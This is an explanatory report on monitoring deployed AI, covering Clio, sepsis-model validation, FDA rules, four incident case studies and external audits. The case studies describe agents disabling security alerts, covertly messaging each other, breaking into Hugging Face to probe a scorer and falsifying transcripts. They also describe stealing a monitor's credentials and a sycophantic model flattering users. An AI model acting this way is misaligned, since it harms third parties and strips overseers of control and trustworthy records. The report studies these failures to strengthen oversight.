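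This event is better evidence than the replay because it was new and the response was real. It still can't establish recall, because any escape the monitors missed would be absent from the public record. The event also happened in frontier training, the only workload with round-the-clock paging, so the three-minute response may not be typical of other workloads.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on the related models GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that engineers had written the monitoring instructions to suit Sol, which explains part of the difference.

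### What live monitoring found that tests did not

Some of the most useful results of live monitoring are specific failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes an agent that disabled security alerts. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include the monitoring notifications sent there. A tester trying to catch sabotage would probably not have thought to try an ordinary request not to send messages.

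Live records can also show how far test results differ from behavior in production. OpenAI studied models that often reason about whether they are being evaluated and what the evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, although one might expect them to behave better in tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though their absolute rates were inaccurate.

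OpenAI accepts that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that blocking an action prevents anyone from seeing what the agent would have done next. Its own researchers also use the models for unusual work, so the findings may not apply to a hospital or a shop. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to provoke failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records after losing data. Staff can use these known failures, as they would planted examples, to measure the monitors' recall.

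### Finding patterns in customers' conversations

A company has much less freedom to read its customers' conversations than its employees' coding sessions. One response is to have software read them and show staff only the patterns. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system of this kind that Anthropic built for its chatbot, Claude. It works in five steps:

- A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details.
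- A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
- A clustering program groups the embeddings. It assigns each one to the nearest of a set of centres, moves every centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
- A language model writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters into broader topics.
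- The system drops clusters that come from too few users, and a language model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

The team tested the method on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. The clusters can therefore be trusted to show which subjects are common, at least when the conversations resemble the synthetic ones.

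The researchers then applied Clio to a million real conversations. The largest group, more than 10%, concerned web and mobile software development. More important for monitoring, Clio revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a monitor that judged conversations one at a time would have passed them all. Comparing Clio's clusters with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers also showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their CVs and had missed some harmful translation requests.

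Anthropic has since used the approach to study how Claude behaves. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analysed 700,000 conversations for the values Claude expressed. A few small clusters showed values Anthropic had not intended, such as dominance and amorality. The researchers think most of these came from users who had bypassed the model's safeguards, so clustering values could help detect such attempts.

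Aggregation makes this work acceptable, but it also hides what a safety team may most need to see. If staff may only see clusters of at least 500 conversations, ten dangerous ones in a million will disappear or merge into a larger, harmless-looking group. A cluster's description can also give the topic accurately without showing whether the answers were right. For instance, if a support bot invented a rule about subscriptions, the cluster might be called "questions about subscription limits". Outsiders can't check the language model's summaries against the conversations, because the conversations stay private.

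OpenAI has described a more direct way to look for failures. A reasoning model reads real interactions and interprets the user's reactions, on the theory that people respond differently when an answer hasn't helped them, sometimes without realising it. For example, a customer might rephrase the same question three times. The method can miss errors that users welcome, such as when a customer thanks the agent for a refund she wasn't owed.

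*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used privacy-preserving analysis to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for cases in which the chatbot might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users rated conversations with more potential for this kind of harm more favourably than others, so a monitor that relied on signs of dissatisfaction might overlook them.

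OpenAI also compares models by removing identifying details from a fixed set of old conversations and having each model continue them from the same point. Differences in behaviour therefore can't come from a change in customers. For agents, another language model has to simulate the tools' replies, and inconsistencies in those replies may reveal to the agent that the setting is artificial.

### Hospitals, where the outcome is often known

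A chatbot company rarely finds out whether a bad answer harmed a user. Hospitals record diagnoses, treatments and deaths, which makes them a better place to measure errors. Models that monitor patients and warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are a good example because hospitals installed them widely before outsiders had checked them. The studies below monitor the models themselves.

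*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software, on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The results below are for the alert threshold the study examined.

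| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Recall was 33%, the false-alarm rate 17% and precision 12%. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only 183 of the patients the model correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so in most cases the alert added little to what the doctors were already doing.

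The timing of a model's predictions can matter more than their average accuracy. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the Epic model on about 77,000 hospital stays. The model's AUC was about 0.87 over the whole stay, but 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and close to chance for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. This is probably because the model picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. A hospital that monitored only the whole-stay AUC would overestimate the model's ability to give early warning.

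Other sepsis models have done better in prospective use. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the other flagged patients. But response times were not randomized. Clinicians may have responded more slowly when a case was confusing or the ward was overloaded, and either could itself raise mortality.

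*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) instead compared outcomes at two emergency departments before and after they introduced a different model, COMPOSER. Among 6,217 patients with sepsis, its introduction was associated with a 1.9 percentage point fall in the hospital death rate. This design avoids comparing quick responders with slow ones, but other changes at the same time could have contributed to the fall.

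These studies evaluate models over a fixed period. There is less research on how hospitals should monitor the models afterwards. Naveed and colleagues cite a scoping review of monitoring methods for health-care AI by Andersen and colleagues, which found little empirical evidence and little practical guidance on how to monitor performance.

The pandemic showed how quickly a hospital may need that guidance. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that daily alerts from the Epic model rose by 43% as the pandemic began, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan's hospital turned its alerts off in April 2020. Hospitals could count alerts immediately, without needing diagnoses, so the count was a fast but crude sign of drift.

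Measuring recall takes longer. The Michigan hospital had about eight sepsis cases a day, or 240 a month. With a true recall of 33%, a month's estimate would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, so staff could easily miss a gradual decline of a few points for several months. Research publications are slower still. The first Michigan validation appeared in June 2021, two and a half years after the earliest hospital stays in its data.

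OpenAI's monitors flagged the September escape within minutes, and Anthropic could search a million conversations for patterns, but outsiders can't calculate an error rate for either system. The hospital studies produced error rates that other researchers could dispute. Their ground truth is imperfect, though, because doctors disagree about which patients have sepsis, and early treatment can make a correct alert look false. Hospitals that publish are also more likely to be large teaching hospitals with their own data scientists, so results from Michigan may not apply well to a rural hospital that bought the same software.

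### Rules for medical devices in use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Some software that advises doctors doesn't count as one if the doctors can independently review the basis for its advice. Device manufacturers must generally report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction within 30 days of becoming aware of it. Like the EU's incident rules, this deadline doesn't limit how long an incident can go undiscovered.

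In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*, covered which metrics and data sources work in practice, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians' use of a device changes over time. The request imposed no new duties, and it suggests that the regulator, like many of the practitioners in NIST's workshops, did not yet have settled answers.

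The FDA has gone further on updates. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A company can therefore retrain a model when its performance falls, provided the plan covers retraining. But the company must first detect the fall, and hospitals usually own the data it would need to do so.

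## Case reports of failures that monitoring missed or caught late

Companies rarely disclose how long they took to notice a failure, but four accounts from 2025 and 2026 give enough dates to work it out. Three concern released products. The fourth concerns agents that OpenAI was testing internally, which broke into Hugging Face's live systems in July 2026.

The dates come mainly from the companies' own reports: OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

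| | ChatGPT update, 2025 | Claude faults, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 24 April | 5 August | 4 March | 11 July |
| First available signal | Expert testers' unease before release | Users' complaints in early August | Users' complaints in March | Staff sightings around 26 May, then a security alert on 27 June |
| Detection | 27 April | Investigation opened in late August | Investigation from early March, last cause found by 20 April | By 16 July at Hugging Face, 20 July at OpenAI |
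| Who detected it | OpenAI staff, helped by users' feedback | Users | Users | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Response | Rollback, 28–29 April | Fixes, 2–18 September | Reversals and fixes on 7, 10 and 20 April | Tests stopped, 19–20 July |
| What the monitoring lacked | A test for flattery | Tests sensitive to faults on some servers | Enough tests of the version customers used | Monitors reading the agents' reasoning, and a shared view of earlier alerts |

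### An update that its testers liked

An April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before release, OpenAI had run tests on stored data, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The results on stored data generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

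The A/B test used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the update. The test was therefore prone to the same errors as the training, like a checking program that reads the same outdated policy file as the refund agent. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

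OpenAI detected the problem fairly quickly after release. Staff watched early use over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday they began the rollback, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints, so it is hard to say how soon OpenAI would have acted on its internal signals alone.

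Human labels combined with an automated judge could have caught the problem before release. Suppose the old model was sycophantic in 5% of conversations and the new one in 10%. If reviewers with a written definition of sycophancy had labelled 500 random conversations from each side of the A/B test, the difference would have been about three times its standard error. At two minutes per conversation, five reviewers could have finished in a day. An automated judge could then have checked more conversations, provided OpenAI calibrated it against the reviewers' labels rather than users' ratings. But someone would first have had to decide to measure sycophancy, and the experts' unease was the best reason to do so.

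### Faults that affected only some requests

Anthropic's 2025 case took longer because three faults overlapped. The first sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. The second, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious errors into code. The third sometimes made the model discard the most probable next word.

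On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers had persistent trouble while others had none.

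Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from normal variation in feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's change. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also made the faults harder to reproduce by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

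The first fault would have been very hard to detect from an overall average. If 10% of answers are normally poor and misrouting doubles that rate, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate to only 10.08%. If Anthropic tolerated one false alarm per million cases, it would need nearly 4 million labelled answers to detect that rise, according to the formula for detection delay. If it tracked each group of servers separately, it would need only about 310 labelled answers from the affected requests. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, detecting the fault from the overall average would take about 10,000 labelled answers.

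Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It could do this without reading anyone's conversations by sending its own test questions to each group of servers. But the questions would have to be sensitive enough to catch the kinds of faults that customers noticed and its earlier evaluations missed.

Detecting the stray characters required much less statistical analysis. A simple program can count answers that contain an unexpected script and pass them to a reviewing model, which can set aside legitimate cases such as translations. The program uses little compute, and the model, which uses more, reviews only the flagged answers. If the system reported only the counts, staff would not need to see the text. This method might have cut an eight-day delay to hours. Anthropic later added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

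Anthropic also wrote on 12 September, before its routing fix was complete, that it saw no ongoing issues (*Model output quality*, 2025, a running public notice). According to its post-mortem, the fix was not fully in place on Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or on Amazon's cloud service until 18 September. The share of requests affected on Amazon's service was small, peaking at 0.18%.

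### A similar decline seven months later

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code again noticed a decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. On 4 March the company reduced the agent's default reasoning because long pauses could make the program look frozen. Anthropic had measured this decline in internal tests, which showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and had accepted it. Customers disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

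The second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep answers short. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

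InfoQ (2026) attributes the misses partly to staff using different builds of the software from the public. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The continuous production tests promised after the 2025 faults might not have caught these faults, which were in the software around the model. Developers who used the model directly were unaffected, so a test of the model alone could have passed throughout.

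According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo, who is outside Anthropic, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching code first towards editing it first. Anthropic's post-mortem doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she reported. Her files may not represent most customers' work, and they were not enough on their own to separate the effects of overlapping changes.

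Her finding suggests a use for formal rules. The rule "Don't edit a file until you have read it" has the same form as the rule against shipping before payment, and a program could check it from the tool calls without a language model. Breaking the rule once may be harmless, but if the share of edits that broke it had risen after 26 March in long-idle sessions, engineers would have known which sessions to examine. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

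Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the full code for context, and Opus 4.6 did not. Like OpenAI's replay of the July attack, this test used a known failure and included no count of false alarms.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI tested an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. It had already received several warnings by then.

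| Date | What the records or staff showed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training leave messages for one another on a shared software service | OpenAI reports none at the time |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees the message board in use, and forbidden internet access | Incident-response leaders still do not grasp the board's significance in July |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
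| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the shared service | Responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control, and rebuild the service; tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face investigates and discloses the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | The security tool flags unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
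| 20 July | Login credentials in OpenAI's evidence match ones that Hugging Face has replaced | The companies connect their investigations |

Agents had been using the shared service in unexpected ways for even longer. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first file they are known to have written to it dates from 20 April, about five weeks before the internal team saw the message board.

The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, was probably the best chance to prevent it. The alert led people to the right test, and they found the message board. They may have let the test continue because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. A rule fixed in advance, such as stopping any test whose agents communicate outside approved channels, might have changed that decision, but a better detector would not have.

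OpenAI's technical report describes a new rule under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI also acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or did not act on.

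*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, once the attack began, the researchers running the tests did not learn from the monitoring what was happening. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of written reasoning on employees' coding agents, not on research work. It later reviewed the stored reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant while the more serious cases had risen sharply, so a monitor that counted every case equally would have shown no trend.

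OpenAI could also have reviewed more of the agents working on tasks that no model had ever solved, much as an operator samples more heavily just below a screen's threshold. These were 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks but made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. OpenAI had reason to focus on these tasks because the benchmark's creators had already suspected that some tasks were impossible.

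Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, understood that the test's automatic scorer did not check how an agent had obtained an answer, so it would have recorded successful cheating as a high score. The agents wrongly believed that it did, and most of their attack on Hugging Face was an effort to learn how the scorer worked.

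The 19 July alert led to action within about five and a half hours. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. If a monitored system can obtain its monitor's credentials, staff may not be able to trust the monitor during an incident.

### Two sets of records

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security signals, and links between those signals exposed the attack. Its staff then used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally take days. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff used an openly available model on their own computers.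 Hugging Face gives no false-alarm rate for its detector. The attack unfolded over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later the two companies compared credentials and found the link. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Combining internal records with outside evidence could therefore have cut up to four days from the delay after the public disclosure, but the breach was already over by then. To prevent the breach, OpenAI would have needed a method that worked on its own records before 11 July. The most plausible candidate is a cascade that read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's replay supports this, within the limits of what a replay can show.

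Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give its formal start as 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation and response were outside their scope, so they do not independently explain why the June alert failed to stop the tests.

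They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the two groups were examining different records or counting different things. Comparing transcripts with network logs the agents could not alter would help settle the matter. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that some activity was missing from their data and that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

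### Comparing the causes

Each of the four cases had several causes.

| Case | No measurement | A measurement nobody acted on in time | A wrong proxy | Scattered records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update | No release test for sycophancy | Expert testers' unease | Users' approval | Not a main cause |
| Claude faults, 2025 | No continuous quality tests on production servers | The jump in complaints on 29 August | Evaluations that missed isolated mistakes | Different symptoms on different platforms |
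| Claude Code, 2026 | Too little use of the public version by staff | Slightly worse test results, accepted for speed | A narrow set of tests | Three changes affecting different users at different times |
| Hugging Face | No monitoring of these agents' reasoning | The alert of 27 June | A score that ignored how agents got their answers | Warnings spread across teams and two companies |

The most important cause differed from case to case. In the ChatGPT case, the wrong proxy did the most damage, because OpenAI gave favourable ratings more weight than the experts' doubts. In Anthropic's 2025 case, the complaints were real evidence, but staff could not match them to a particular change. A log linking each complaint to its server and software version would probably have saved more time than another benchmark. For Claude Code, the main weakness was that staff tested something different from what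 customers used. OpenAI's measurement worked in June, but the company then made a poor decision.

Users gave the earliest warning in both Anthropic cases, but a company can't rely on users to report every kind of failure. Many people liked the flattering version of ChatGPT, at least in a short test. The Hugging Face agents had no customer who could complain, and the people they harmed worked for another company.

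Hindsight also makes the causes look clearer than they were. Staff who saw one alert on 27 June did not know which of their alerts would later matter. The published accounts leave out the alerts that looked just as alarming and turned out to be harmless, so readers can't tell whether stopping the test was an obvious choice.

### What case reports cannot show

No one can calculate a failure rate from these reports. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which is rare information about how many opportunities for failure there were, but it doesn't say how many of the other updates had problems too small to cause a public outcry. The reports can't be used to calculate a monitor's recall either, because if a monitor stopped 99 bad updates and missed one, an outsider might read only about the one it missed.

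The table omits failures that nobody noticed. This probably makes detection look faster than it is, because a case is recorded only after someone detects the failure. A fault that began in 2025 and is still undiscovered has a longer delay than any in the table. Incident-reporting laws have the same limitation.

Publication also depends on companies. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much detail about its infrastructure, but did so because of the scope and complexity of the faults. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

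According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst in depth. These logs would be more useful if they included near misses and false alarms. Calculating rates from them would also require companies to publish how many agent runs or model updates they had monitored.

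## Proposals and trials of auditing by outsiders

Companies control most of the evidence about their own failures, so some researchers, and lately some companies, have proposed letting outsiders check it. This fourth hybrid method combines a company's internal records with outside verification. Verma, Padh and Thelisson explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that outsiders tend to distrust internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the results. An external auditor can be more objective, but only about what the company lets the auditor see. Access can be as limited as sending questions to a publicly available service or as extensive as working in the company's offices for months. A company can also use cryptography to prove a fact to an auditor without revealing the data behind it.

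### Testing a model from outside

With black-box access, an auditor can at least check whether a vendor is still serving the same model. A vendor might store the model's weights with fewer digits to save money, or retrain the model slightly, without telling customers. If the retailer's refund agent began to behave oddly, the retailer would want to know whether the vendor had changed the model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a two-sample test, which compares two sets of data to judge whether they come from the same source. The tester sends each prompt several times to the vendor's service and to a reference copy of the model, then compares the answers. The researchers found that tests based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) worked well:

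MMD² = S(served, served) + S(reference, reference) − 2 × S(served, reference)

S is the average similarity of two answers drawn at random from the groups in brackets. Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If 70% of the reference copy's answers and 50% of the served model's are "yes", MMD² is 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.08. If the share is 70% for both, MMD² is 0.

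Small samples from identical models also differ a little by chance. The tester can therefore shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times, and raise an alarm only if the real difference is larger than 95% of the differences between the shuffled groups. This sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median recall of 77.4% across the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried. For 25 prompts, that would mean only 250 queries. They then tested commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. In 11 of 31 cases, the answers differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of these differences.

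*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens and needs one token of output per query. The paper reports that the test can detect a single step of retraining at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The test works only if the vendor discloses the probabilities.

Both tests detect a difference, but the difference may be harmless. A model with rounded weights may word its answers slightly differently and still make equally good refund decisions. If the vendor keeps its weights secret, the retailer has no reference copy and would have to save a set of answers as a baseline. With answers saved in March, it could tell whether the model had changed since then, but not whether the March version was the one the vendor had advertised.

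The tests also miss anything that doesn't affect the answers to the chosen prompts. The retailer's outdated policy file, for example, is outside the model. And a vendor that recognised the test prompts could send them to the original model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares this risk to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently during emissions tests. An auditor could make the test prompts harder to recognise by making them look like ordinary customers' messages.

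### Working inside the company

On 14 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, proposed a much deeper kind of assessment. Assessors would first survey the serious misbehaviour a developer has already recorded, then test whether that record understates the risk.

The second step matters because a company's records contain only what its monitors or staff noticed. Suppose the records contain 40 serious cases. If the assessors provoke 50 similar cases and the monitors catch 20, recall is about 40% and the true number of serious cases may be about 100. This estimate assumes provoked cases are as easy to catch as natural ones, which would be hard to confirm.

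Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR proposes giving assessors access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying the same questions, including training code and simulation tools. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR also wants private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

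Two developers had already promised something close to this. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same that day.

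Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, but may not share customers' data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

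OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using samples of the agents' transcripts, saved versions of the model and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is narrower than what METR proposed. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

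Apollo's assessment is the most relevant to monitoring. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to work secretly against OpenAI, that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to do so during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

The terms vary widely, even within one company.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
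|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | One researcher each, accompanied on site; internal code, documents and some technical staff | Public summary only; OpenAI could redact, and the assessors could not disclose the redactions |
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly dispute redactions |
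| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; selected models and alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

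Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These restrictions give employees good reason not to report, for example, that managers ignored an alert.

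OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources available to assessors who need them. That is much more than black-box access, but as thezvi notes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a central purpose of Amodei's original proposal.

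### What inside access has produced so far

The clearest results for monitoring come from METR and Redwood Research's summer pilot at OpenAI. According to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), they found several ways for agents to escape review and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. The public has seen only a summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received. Two outsiders found these faults in three weeks, which is good evidence that inside access is useful, although it can't show how many faults they missed.

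Outside reviewers have also disagreed publicly with a company about risk. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

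Readers can do little to check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly how much evidence is missing, which it did not know about the summer pilot at OpenAI.

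A company can redact little from a review and still give the reviewers limited access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. METR had more access in its pilot earlier that year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave it access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

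### Proving compliance without disclosure

If the main obstacle is secrecy, a company could try to prove that it complied with a rule without showing the evidence. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain how this works for AI. Software first rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. The prover then shows that it knows a secret w for which

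C(x, w) = y

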